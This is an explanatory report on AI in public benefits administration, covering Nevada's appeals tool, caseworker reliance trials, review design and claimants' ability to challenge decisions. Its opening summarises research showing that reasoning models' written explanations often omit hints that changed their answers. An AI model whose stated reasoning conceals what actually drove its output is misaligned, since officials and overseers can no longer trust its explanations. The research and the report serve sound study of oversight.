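In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so the amount of detail in an explanation does not show that it is complete.

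Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. This happened with 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

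The two results are compatible because a capable model that rarely contradicts itself on plain factual questions may still leave out an influence that a reader would want to know about. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may do better.

In a benefits office, the equivalent of the hint might be a note in Joan's file that the agency "usually refuses these", or her surname. If the note made the model more likely to draft a refusal, the draft might still discuss only staffing levels and good cause, and a closer reading would not reveal the note's effect. The agency could check for that effect by removing the note, running the file again and comparing the drafts.

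### Testing explanations against the law in California

A program can check whether the stated reason for a decision justifies the result under the law, even without information about how the decision was made. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a checker for CalFresh, California's food-assistance scheme.

OpenAI's o1 model translated each provision of the state's eligibility manual into logical rules, which the system stores with citations to their source. The same model translates the agency's explanation into the same kind of logic. The facts of the case, such as income and household size, come from the published record of an appeal hearing. A solver, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks the rules, facts, explanation and outcome against each other.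 If they conflict, it lists the provisions involved. This step uses no language model, so the same input always gives the same answer.

In one case, San Diego County ended a man's food assistance because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month at Target and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41. The researchers used a limit of $2,082. Because a household above the limit is ineligible, the explanation was consistent with the outcome, and the solver accepted them. When the researchers changed only the outcome, to "eligible", the solver found a contradiction and identified the right provision.

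The hearing record, which the researchers reprint, also shows what this check cannot do. The county had actually applied a lower limit of $1,354, though the man's income was above both figures. He told the hearing that someone had assured him unemployment benefit would not count as income. His wages alone were well below either limit, so the dispute was only about whether the benefit counted. But the explanation quoted from his notice gives no figures and does not mention that the county had counted the benefit. He needed to know this to challenge the decision, yet the explanation passed the legal test without it. An agency could fix this by requiring every income refusal to list each amount counted and the limit applied.

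The researchers tested 50 cases, each in its original form and with the outcome reversed. The solver gave the right answer about 98% of the time, and its only errors were on student status.

| Subject | Correct results | Accuracy in naming the provision (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |

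F1 measures both whether the list includes the right provision and how few wrong ones come with it. A perfect list scores 1. A list with the right provision and two irrelevant ones scores 0.5, which is close to the result for income. A lawyer could still use such a list but would have to pick out the relevant provision.

These results are good, but the test was easy. The faulty examples all had the form "your income is too high, so we have approved your claim", a mistake no real notice is likely to contain. More realistic faults would be using last year's limit or missing an exemption, and the study did not measure how often the system catches those. The same model translated the law and the explanation, so if it misread a term the same way in both, the translations would agree and the solver would not detect the error. The solver also does not check the facts it is given, so it would accept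 a refusal based on an invented payslip.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that their logic cannot capture discretionary standards. Once a lawyer has approved the translated rules, such a checker could therefore help check thresholds and fixed conditions, but it could not determine whether Joan had good cause to quit.

### Checking a summary or draft before anyone relies on it

An agency can combine these lessons into a routine that begins with breaking the text into single statements and finding the support for each one. In this invented example, a model has drafted a refusal of Joan's claim.

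| Statement in the draft | Where to look | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| She quit on 4 May. | Employer's reply, page 2 | Supported |
| She complained about staffing in March. | Claimant's statement, page 1 | Supported |
| She never told her employer that the loading bay was unsafe. | The whole file | False: she mentioned the bay in an email of 11 April |
| The law requires a worker to complain in writing before quitting. | The section the draft cites | Misstated: the section requires a complaint but not a written one |

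Statements about absence, like the third one, need special care because a draft can't cite a page for something that did not happen. A checker who looks only at references will find none to test, so somebody has to search the file. Such statements often determine whether a claim succeeds, because "there is no evidence that she complained" is a typical ground for refusal.

Software can do some of the checking. If the model must attach a page number and a short quotation to every positive statement, ordinary code can confirm that the quoted words appear on that page. The official still has to read the surrounding text, because "the police had come to my house" means something different if the sentence continues "to return my bicycle".

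For each rule in the draft, the official should open the cited source and confirm that it exists, that the rule was in force on the relevant date, and that the draft states its condition in full.

None of this finds omissions, so the agency also needs to check the file against the summary. Before reading the summary, the official can list the legal questions in the case and note the evidence on each while going through the file. For Elias, one question would be whether the police are still looking for him, and the note beside it would include the January visit. Comparing the notes with the summary then shows what is missing. A second model could also search the transcript for relevant facts that the summary lacks. It would probably find some, but it might miss the same facts as the first model, so its list should supplement the official's notes.

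The agency should then run the same file several times, with the settings it uses for real claims, and compare the outcomes and the facts in each version. This is necessary even with the randomness set to zero, because models sometimes still picked different winners when Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave them the same legal question repeatedly. If a decisive fact is missing from 30% of runs, there is an 83% chance that some of five runs will include it and others will not. If it is missing from only 5%, the chance is 23%. Repeated runs cannot reveal a fact that the model omits every time, so consistent summaries may still be incomplete.

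The agency can also test whether the result depends on something with no legal relevance. For example, it can check whether the result changes when it puts the employer's account after Joan's instead of before it, corrects her spelling, or asks for a draft on whether the agency should refuse her instead of whether she qualifies.

If seven of ten drafts refuse Joan's claim and three allow it, an adjudicator should see where the drafts differ and decide the point from the evidence. The agency shouldn't go with the majority, because the split suggests that the case depends on a judgement the law has not settled or on a fact that some drafts missed.

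Checking takes up some of the time that the model saves. A summary might contain 40 statements. If each one links to the right line of the transcript, an official might check it in 30 seconds. Checking all 40 would then take 20 minutes, nearly all of the 23 minutes saved in the Home Office's pilot. Without links, at two minutes a statement, checking would take 80 minutes, longer than the comparison group spent on the transcript itself. For most decisions, reading the transcript first and then using a linked summary to find passages again would be quicker and safer.

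## Making human review effective

Nevada has promised that a person will review every unemployment ruling its new AI tool drafts. This review protects claimants only if the reviewer catches and corrects the draft's errors. Recent experiments give some idea of how often reviewers do this and what helps them.

### Nevada's appeals tool

Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes a state's 2024 plan for handling unemployment appeals. A referee hears both sides by video. Software transcribes the hearing and sends the transcript and documents to a Google model, which also searches the state's unemployment law and earlier appeals. The tool then drafts a ruling that approves, refuses or changes the benefit. The referee signs and issues the ruling if they agree with it. Otherwise, they revise it and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

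The agency hoped to start in summer 2024, but the tool was not accurate enough. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, told The Nevada Independent in March 2026 that staff had fixed both faults and would start using the tool within weeks. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) puts the original contract at about $1.38 million. By March 2026 the price of the whole project was $2.6 million, of which the agency had spent $1.1 million.

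Nevada does not appear to have published results since then. A later opinion article in The Nevada Independent treats the rollout as under way and complains that claimants cannot opt out and may not learn that the tool is processing their appeals.

Officials had described the tool as a success well before the rollout. In May 2025 the agency's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, spoke of it as if referees already used it and linked it to the end of the appeals backlog, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. The agency's 2025 award entry, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service*, reported that decisions took up to 75% less time. But the backlog had already fallen from more than 40,000 appeals to under 5,000 when Gizmodo reported on the newly approved contract in 2024, so the tool can't have caused that fall. The 75% figure may come from tests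 instead of live appeals.

The state's estimates of the time involved have also changed. The first row below comes from The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, the second from Route Fifty, and the third from the March 2026 report.

| Date | Ruling without the tool | Draft by the tool | Referee's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 3 hours on average | 5 minutes | Not stated |
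| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

The latest estimate allows more time for review, which is an improvement. An average ruling would still take 15 to 35 minutes instead of three hours, but the simplest rulings, which a referee can write in 10 minutes, would take longer with the tool.

Even 30 minutes leaves little time to return to the evidence. If people speak at 150 words a minute, a one-hour hearing produces a 9,000-word transcript, which takes 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Some hearings last five hours. Stanfield responds that referees took part in the hearing and know what to look for. This gives them an advantage over an official who sees only a file, although the advantage shrinks if they open the draft weeks later. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents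 claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings would appear only if the review was "very cursory".

The contract requires a success rate of 90%, meaning that state workers judge nine out of ten decisions correct. Sewell wants the true rate to be somewhat higher. The measured rate also depends on the reviewers, because it rises when they overlook mistakes. A missed mistake may also be permanent. Elizabeth Carmona, also of Nevada Legal Services, warned that a ruling based on an invented fact might stand, because a court could not substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's.

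### The Los Angeles trial

The most detailed evidence on how benefits workers respond to a model's right and wrong answers comes from an experiment in Los Angeles. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers, with an average of four years' experience, from charities that help people apply for CalFresh food assistance. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules without looking anything up.

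The questions were hard on purpose. The researchers based them on mistakes that government auditors had found in real cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability.

A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were writing it. Models had written these suggestions in advance, and experts helped choose the most helpful correct one and, where available, the most plausible wrong one. The researchers could therefore set the proportion of correct suggestions, from 53% for some participants to 100% for others.

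| Correct suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Suggestions helped on average, even in the group that saw many wrong ones. But the averages hide two opposite errors, over-reliance and under-reliance.

Caseworkers relied too much on wrong suggestions. On the 35 questions where at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers who saw no suggestion answered 38% correctly. Those who saw a wrong one answered just under 20% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The drop was largest on the easy questions, where 75% of unaided answers were right and a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Many caseworkers apparently got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own.

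Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output. When every suggestion was correct, caseworkers answered 65% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22% unaided, but they could have scored 100% by copying the suggestions. Their overall accuracy fell below that of the suggestions once the suggestions were about 80% correct, and the gap widened above 90%. The researchers call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it the larger problem if chatbots keep improving.

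Both errors occurred because caseworkers could not tell which suggestions to trust. They said they followed the suggestions about 70% of the time, and this rate did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Their opinion of a chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). Telling them to trust the suggestions more would therefore have reduced one error and increased the other.

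The figures also allow a rough estimate of how accurate suggestions must be before they help. On easy questions, caseworkers scored about 85% with a correct suggestion, about 25% with a wrong one and 75% with none. If *p* is the share of correct suggestions, they break even when:

85*p* + 25(1 − *p*) = 75, so *p* = 0.83

Suggestions on easy questions would therefore do harm unless at least 83% of them were correct. On hard questions, suggestions would help even if only one in five were correct. The 83% figure is very approximate, because only four of the questions with wrong suggestions were easy. But it points to a sensible policy of offering suggestions mainly on questions where staff struggle.

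The median question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, so the suggestions saved almost no time. Nearly 37% of participants failed a question that checked whether they were reading carefully. The main analysis included them because distraction is part of the job. Excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

### What prepared answers leave out

In live work, a caseworker has to notice that a question needs looking up, describe the client's situation to the chatbot and judge a free-form reply. The trial removed all of these steps. It also used the best suggestions the experts could find and asked multiple-choice questions, which are easier for a model. The real chatbot that inspired the study, made by the company Nava, answered 85% of 89 questions correctly in multiple-choice form but 76% in open form.

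Other differences could have skewed the results either way. The suggestions did not quote the rules, and quotations might have helped caseworkers spot the wrong suggestions. Nobody's rent depended on the participants' answers, so they may have taken less care than usual. They also saw the suggestions in only one test, so the trial cannot show how people behave after using a tool for six months.

A live pilot of Nava's chatbot suggests that many staff would hardly use it. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues followed 61 caseworkers in six Los Angeles organisations for 14 weeks. About 65% of those with access tried the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use fell over time. Caseworkers who never use the chatbot cannot be misled by it, but they also get no help from it with hard questions.

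The people in both studies were advising claimants. A Nevada referee has legal training in a single programme, has heard the witnesses and must sign a ruling, so may catch more mistakes than a charity worker who covers a dozen programmes. But the referee reviews a complete argument for one outcome, which may be harder to resist than a short suggestion. Nobody has published a comparable trial with referees.

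### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They tend to miss an algorithm's mistakes, and when they override it they often make the result worse. Second, requiring human review falsely reassures the public and lets agencies adopt algorithms that would otherwise be too unreliable or controversial to use. When something goes wrong, the frontline official who signed is blamed instead of the managers and suppliers who chose the system.

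Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of review works. The public could then examine that justification, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, extends the argument to general-purpose models. An older tool produced a score, and the official decided whether it made sense given everything else known about the case. A language model does the official's analysis. Checking that analysis properly means repeating it, so the official saves time only by checking less.

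That is persuasive when the analysis consists of weighing evidence. It is less persuasive when the work is mostly searching, because finding a date in 55 pages takes much longer than confirming it on a page someone has already marked. An experiment on court files supports this distinction.

When someone sued for a debt does not respond, an American court can rule for the creditor by default, but staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool that marks whether each requirement is satisfied and shows the supporting quotation or table from the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, gave each 12 real cases and let half of the students use the tool.

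Across requirements, students with the tool were correct 5.3 percentage points more often on average, a relative gain of 6%, and worked about 26% faster. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that students without it had avoided. The gains were largest when students had to search several pages for a fact. For example, accuracy on the date of the last payment rose from 78% to 88%, and the work took a third less time. The gains were not statistically significant for tracing who had owned the debt, which needs more reasoning.

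This is good evidence that human review of a model's work can succeed, at least for fixed requirements with a source to check, though it does not refute Green. Students with the tool were slightly more accurate than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, but the overall difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that their review improved on the tool's recommendations. None of the requirements resembled the question of whether Joan Pruitt had good cause to quit.

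The same study shows how weak ordinary human review can be. Staff at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case. The court rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. Students without AI rejected 8 of 11 cases with such defects, and students with AI rejected 9. The students had a checklist and up to 10 minutes per case, which may explain more of the difference between them and the court than the AI does. The groups were not matched, but an agency that wants better decisions should consider giving reviewers more time and a checklist before it buys a model.

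Research on judges complicates Green's first point in another way. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of that research, cites a trial in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm, but others may have departed from it out of racial bias, since Black defendants received longer sentences. Allowing officials to override a model therefore protects claimants only if the officials use that freedom well.

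Green's demand for evidence still applies. Nevada has told the public that a referee will review each draft, but it has not said how many wrong drafts referees catch.

### How many errors a review leaves

A hypothetical example shows why that number matters. Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 rulings, of which 80 are wrong. Reviewers correct half of the wrong ones, but they also change 1% of the 920 correct ones to a wrong result.

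- Wrong drafts that reviewers miss: 80 × 0.5 = 40
- Correct drafts that they spoil: 920 × 0.01 = about 9
- Wrong rulings issued: 49

Review has reduced the error rate from 8% to 4.9%. If reviewers caught only 10% of the wrong drafts, 72 would remain, and the 9 spoiled ones would bring the total to 81, which is one more than with no review at all. In general, review improves accuracy only when:

draft error rate × share caught > share of correct drafts × share spoiled

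A better model makes this condition harder to meet. If only 20 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong and reviewers caught half, they would correct 10 and introduce errors into about 10 that had been right, leaving the number of wrong drafts about the same. Catching half may also become harder, because an official who sees one mistake in 50 drafts has little reason to expect one in the next. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes a similar point about systems that are usually right.

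More thorough review catches more mistakes but uses up more of the time the tool saves. The next table keeps the 80 wrong drafts and the 1% spoilage, and assumes that a referee takes three hours to write a ruling without the tool, or 3,000 hours for 1,000 rulings. The catch rates and review times are invented.

| What the referee does | Minutes per ruling | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong rulings issued | Staff hours saved |
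|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skims the draft | 5 | 10% | 81 | 2,917 |
| Checks the pages and laws it cites | 30 | 50% | 49 | 2,500 |
| Reads the whole file as well | 120 | 80% | 25 | 1,000 |
| Reads the file, decides, then compares the draft | 165 | 90% | 17 | 250 |

Moving from the second row to the third takes 1,500 more hours and prevents 24 wrong rulings. At $50 an hour, preventing each wrong ruling costs about $3,100, which may be less than a wrongly refused claimant loses. The move also reduces the saving in referees' time from 83% to 33%. An agency that has promised its legislature the larger saving will be under pressure to limit review to 30 minutes, or even five.

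Whether the tool is worth having depends on how many rulings referees got wrong without it, which the table does not show. If they got 60 in 1,000 wrong, the 30-minute review would reduce errors, but the skim would increase them. If they got 20 wrong, only the deepest review would reduce errors.

### Designs that may help reviewers

Several changes to the reviewer's work could raise the share of mistakes caught without adding as much time as a second full reading.

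Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the model's draft. In the Los Angeles trial, three-quarters of unaided answers to the easy questions were right, so answers recorded first would have conflicted with many of the wrong suggestions. For a Nevada referee, the easiest time to do this is just after the hearing. Spending five minutes per appeal noting the outcome, the main facts and any doubts would take 83 hours for 1,000 appeals. The referee could still change the outcome after reading the draft, but would have to write down why. Spatola's research, described in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), also linked tools that supply a direct answer to growing reliance, which later made people less able to spot even obvious errors.

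**Planted errors.** A supervisor can place known mistakes among the drafts and count how many each reviewer catches. In Nevada, the software could alter a copy of a genuine draft, for example by changing the date of a complaint, and reveal the change as soon as the referee tries to sign, so that no claimant receives the altered ruling. Old appeals would not work there, because a referee would notice a hearing they had never attended. The set should also include unusual drafts that are correct, to measure how many of them reviewers wrongly change.

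The agency needs enough of these tests to estimate how often reviewers catch errors. If a referee catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. If a whole office catches 50 of 100, the range is about 40% to 60%. The tests should continue as long as the tool is in use, since Spatola's findings suggest that a reviewer who does well in the first week may not do so in the sixth month.

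**Minimum time.** Software can block a signature until the draft has been open for, say, 20 minutes. This stops the fastest approvals, but a referee can leave the draft open while answering email. A limit on workload is probably more useful. In a seven-hour day, a referee has 35 minutes per review with a target of 12 reviews, but only 14 minutes with a target of 30, regardless of the agency's guidance.

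Nevada's 2024 plan made it easier for referees to agree with the tool than to disagree. Referees who disagreed had to rewrite the ruling and then go through an investigation, instead of just signing. Investigating disagreements is a good way to find faults in the tool, but it may discourage referees from reporting them. The agency could investigate an equal number of randomly chosen agreements, so that being investigated doesn't imply blame. It should also count rewriting time towards referees' targets and keep disagreement rates out of performance reviews.

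**Tracking each reviewer's changes.** The software can record what each reviewer changed and why. The records are of little use without a measure of whether the changes were right. In the example of 1,000 drafts, the reviewers changed 49, correcting 40 and making 9 worse. Someone who picked 49 drafts at random to change would correct only about 4. Managers can use the records, together with the results on planted errors, to identify reviewers who approve everything or who rewrite good drafts. If managers use the records to push everyone towards the average, they will discourage careful reviewers too.

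Most of this list lacks direct evidence, and the two experiments described above cover only part of it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on oversight consists mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments, and that there are large gaps in what is known about what reviewers do at work.

| Design | Evidence from the two experiments |
|---|---|
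| Quotations from the file beside each finding | Worledge and colleagues tested a tool that had them, but not the same tool without them |
| Checklist of requirements | Both groups of students had one, so its effect is unknown |
| Deciding before seeing the draft | Not tested; participants saw the suggestion with the question |
| Planted errors | Gosciak and colleagues used them to measure reliance, but not as a routine safeguard |
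| Minimum time | Not tested; the students had a maximum |
| Protection for staff who disagree | Not tested |
| Tracking each reviewer's changes | Both teams recorded decisions, but neither tested whether feedback improved them |

An agency can fill some of these gaps itself. It can show half of its referees the draft immediately and the other half only after they have recorded an outcome, then compare how many planted errors each group catches.

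None of these designs helps with a draft that no referee examines. To save time, an agency may send referees only the drafts that the software scores as uncertain, but then any mistakes in the drafts it scores as confident are issued without review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on reviewers' competence. A referee should therefore review every draft ruling that could deny someone a benefit or take one away. If the agency reviews some drafts more deeply than others, it should also give the deepest review to a random sample of the confident drafts.

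*Beyond accuracy* also recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. That would address part of Green's concern about blame. An agency could name the manager who set the referees' workload. It could also decide in advance that if the referees catch fewer than half of the planted errors in a quarter, they will go back to writing rulings themselves until the manager finds out why.

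## Giving claimants a way to challenge the result

Even well-organised human review will let some wrong drafts through, and the claimant may be the only person who can see the mistake. Suppose an adjudicator signs the faulty refusal of Joan Pruitt's claim. The refusal states that she never told the warehouse its loading bay was unsafe, but she did so in an email of 11 April, which both the model and the adjudicator missed. In her state, Joan has ten days to respond.

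What she can do in that time depends on contestability, a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and get it changed if it is wrong. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes 17 recommendations on the subject, following a workshop with American officials, technology companies and advocates. They argue that an agency must plan for challenges when it first considers using a system, even one that only supports a human decision.

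### The steps of a challenge

Joan first needs to know that a model took part and what it did. Landau and colleagues recommend telling each affected person, and informing the public before the agency adopts the system. A general statement that the agency uses AI would not help her much. If she knows that a model summarised her file, she can check the summary for gaps. The UK Home Office does not tell asylum claimants that a model summarises their interviews, according to Open Rights Group, and has not entered its tools in the government's public register of algorithms.

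Joan also needs a list of the documents the model received and copies of its summary and draft. If the email is not on the list, the agency lost it before the model ran. If it is on the list but not in the summary, the model left it out. Either way, she can point to one missing item instead of arguing her whole case again.

Correcting the summary is easier before anyone decides the claim. The agency could send it to Joan along with the employer's account and give her a few days to reply. It should not treat silence as agreement, because she may not have received the summary or understood it. She should also be able to raise points that nobody asked about, such as a supervisor's threat to dock her pay if she stopped work. Landau and colleagues argue that a person must be able to present anything relevant to the legal standard, even if the automated process had no place for it.

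If Joan phones, she needs to reach someone who can open her file, record a correction and extend the deadline. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) interviewed 37 people who had received decisions on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit. In DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), one describes waiting about an hour and 45 minutes to speak to an adviser. Another found out what evidence the department wanted only by speaking to an adviser.

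Someone who has not seen the draft should then decide the claim afresh. This official should receive the original evidence and Joan's corrections, but not the model's summary, its draft or the first ruling. Nor should the official receive a new summary from the same model, which might omit the same email. Joan's letter will reveal that the agency refused her, but the official can still establish the facts from the evidence before opening the first ruling and explaining any difference. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed public submissions on AI policy and found that most wanted the same routes of challenge as for human decisions, with an emphasis on human review.

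Joan also needs money to live on while she waits. Cases that the UK's benefits tribunal closed between April and June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). After 37 weeks, a person who should have been receiving £76.70 a week, the standard PIP rate for help with daily living, would be owed about £2,840. An agency that has cut or stopped a benefit should keep paying the old amount until the fresh decision, and one that claims a debt should stop collecting it until then. Carney reports that Australian officials suspended recovery of some overpayments reasonably promptly after a 2024 tribunal ruling on how they had allocated people's earnings. Joan has never received a payment, and the agency may have no power to pay her before it approves her claim, but it can still decide her case quickly and pay any arrears at once.

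### Two notices for the same refusal

A language model could easily write this notice:

> Dear Ms Pruitt, thank you for your patience while we considered your claim. We know that leaving a job can be stressful. After carefully reviewing all the available information, including the accounts from you and your former employer, we have concluded that the circumstances of your separation do not meet the program's requirements. We use advanced tools, with human oversight, to make every decision fair and consistent. If you disagree, you may be able to request a review within the applicable time limit.

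The agency could send the same paragraph to thousands of other people by changing only the name. A useful notice for the same decision might read:

> We have refused your claim for unemployment benefit from 10 May. You quit on 4 May because of short staffing and an unsafe loading bay. You can get benefit if you quit over unsafe conditions after giving your employer a chance to fix them (section 12). We found that you complained about staffing in March but never told your employer about the loading bay. We read your statement, your emails to your supervisor of 9 March and 11 April, and the warehouse's reply of 20 May. A language model summarised these documents and drafted this decision. Adjudicator R. Lopez reviewed the draft and made the decision. We enclose the summary and the draft. If we got something wrong, you can call 555-0142 or return the enclosed form by 8 June and tell us what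 we missed. You do not need new evidence. Another adjudicator, who has not seen the draft, will decide again. You can still appeal to a referee afterwards. Meanwhile, you should keep filing your weekly reports. If we change the decision, we will pay you from 10 May. For free legal help, you can call 555-0188.

The second notice is as wrong as the first, but Joan can find the error in a minute because the notice lists her 11 April email reporting the loading bay and then states that she never reported it.

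The enclosed form and the telephone number address problems people described in DWP's interviews. Some could not remember reading that they could challenge the decision, and others understood how to do so only after rereading the letter several times or getting help. One went in to work while sick to print the form. Another thought a phone call explaining the refusal would have helped.

AI researchers often propose a different kind of explanation, which tells a person what change would have produced a better result. For Joan, it might be that she would have qualified if she had reported the loading bay. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, point out that this approach assumes the decision was correct and leaves the person to apply again with different facts. Joan did report the bay, so her facts do not need to change.

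### The record an agency must keep

The agency can supply the notice and its enclosures only if its software saves the following whenever the model runs.

| What to keep | What it can settle in Joan's case |
|---|---|
| Inputs: the exact text of every document, in order | Whether the email of 11 April reached the model |
| Instructions and settings | Whether the agency asked for a balanced summary or for grounds to refuse |
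| Retrieved documents, with their dates | Whether the model had the current rule on complaints |
| Model name and version | Which other claims the same model handled |
| Outputs, including discarded drafts | Whether the error began in the summary or the draft |
| Human edits and the documents the official opened | Whether the adjudicator looked at the email |

Landau and colleagues go further and recommend that a system be able to reproduce a challenged decision by giving the same output for the same inputs. Many language models could not do this, because their answers vary between runs and suppliers retire old versions. For an individual challenge, the saved output is enough to show what the adjudicator saw, and another official can decide the claim again from the evidence. Reproducing decisions is more useful for finding out how often a fault occurs, so an agency's contract should require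 the supplier to keep the old version available at least until the time for appeals has passed.

Each claim also needs a label showing that a model handled it. The department had not labelled Robodebt cases, so staff helping the royal commission had to search debt files by hand for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings. Carney explains that they could do this for cases that had reached the tribunal but not for internal reviews. As a result, nobody knows how many people asked for an internal review, lost and did not appeal to the tribunal.

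A full record can expose other people's private information. Joan's file might contain a co-worker's medical details, and an asylum file might identify a witness who is still in danger. The agency can remove details that played no part in the decision and mark where it has done so. If it relied on a confidential passage, it should tell the claimant the substance so that she can respond, and let the tribunal see the full text.

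The agency already holds the claim file, so most of the new personal data is in the summaries and drafts. It should limit and log staff access to these, forbid the supplier to use them for other purposes, and set a date for deleting them. Faults can take years to emerge, so that date shouldn't be too early. An agency could delete drafts some time after the last date for a late appeal but keep a record of the model version, the main findings and the outcome for longer, so that it still knows which original files to reopen if a fault emerges.

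Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold information. Landau and colleagues recommend barring contractors from using trade secrets to obstruct a challenge. Joan does not need the model's internal code, though an expert investigating a wider fault might need more access. She may need the agency's instructions to the model. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office has refused to release these for its asylum tools. An agency might reasonably keep instructions for detecting fraud from the public, but a tribunal should still be able to see them. Secrecy is harder to justify for an instruction to summarise someone's evidence.

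### Why information is not enough

For their 2024 study, Karusala and colleagues interviewed 44 people about land deeds in villages near Chennai, India, and housing assistance around Boston. The interviewees included applicants and the charity workers, lawyers and officials who dealt with them. Neither place used algorithms for these decisions. The researchers wanted to learn, before agencies automate such decisions, how poor and marginalised people challenge them.

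Near Chennai, many women from the Irula, an Indigenous community, were reluctant to meet officials alone. Some people feared retaliation, and residents of one village believed a local leader had withheld their housing because they had not supported him in an election. Irula coordinators from a charity went with applicants to meetings and helped families write joint letters.

In Boston, applicants generally had ten days to answer the housing authority. One woman, an immigrant from El Salvador, did not want to "stir up trouble" by appealing. She needed her case manager, who understood the explanation and could guide her through the appeal. She won, but she told the researchers, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied."

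The researchers call this help accompaniment, a term from global health for support that continues until the person receiving it considers the task finished. They argue that public services should do more of this work themselves. In Joan's case, the agency could phone her about an apparent gap before refusing the claim, let her authorise a caseworker to see the whole record, and pay local charities to help with challenges. The study is too small to show how often people need such help, but it gives agencies good reason to test their challenge process with the people least likely to use it.

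### Who appeals and who wins

The UK publishes unusually detailed figures on challenges to PIP decisions. A claimant must first ask for an internal review, called a mandatory reconsideration, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. The table uses figures from DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) for decisions made between January 2021 and December 2025. Some challenges are still in progress.

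| | First decisions | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Led to a request for internal review | 20% | 12% |
| Internal reviews that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Appeals in which DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Appeals won by the claimant at a hearing | 65% | 80% |
| Share of all decisions appealed | 7% | 4% |
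| Share of all decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

More recent results are similar. Between April and June 2026, claimants won 67% of PIP hearings and 45% of Universal Credit hearings, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. The tribunal received 46,000 new appeals about benefits, 55% more than a year earlier. About 129,000 cases were waiting, though the tribunal service thinks it may have overcounted these by about 5,000.

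Both sides can use these figures misleadingly. A minister could say that tribunals overturn only 3% of first decisions, but that percentage includes decisions that never reached a hearing, as if tribunals had upheld them, even when people had received everything they asked for. A campaigner could say that tribunals overturn 65%, but that figure covers only the small group who went through an internal review, appealed and reached a hearing.

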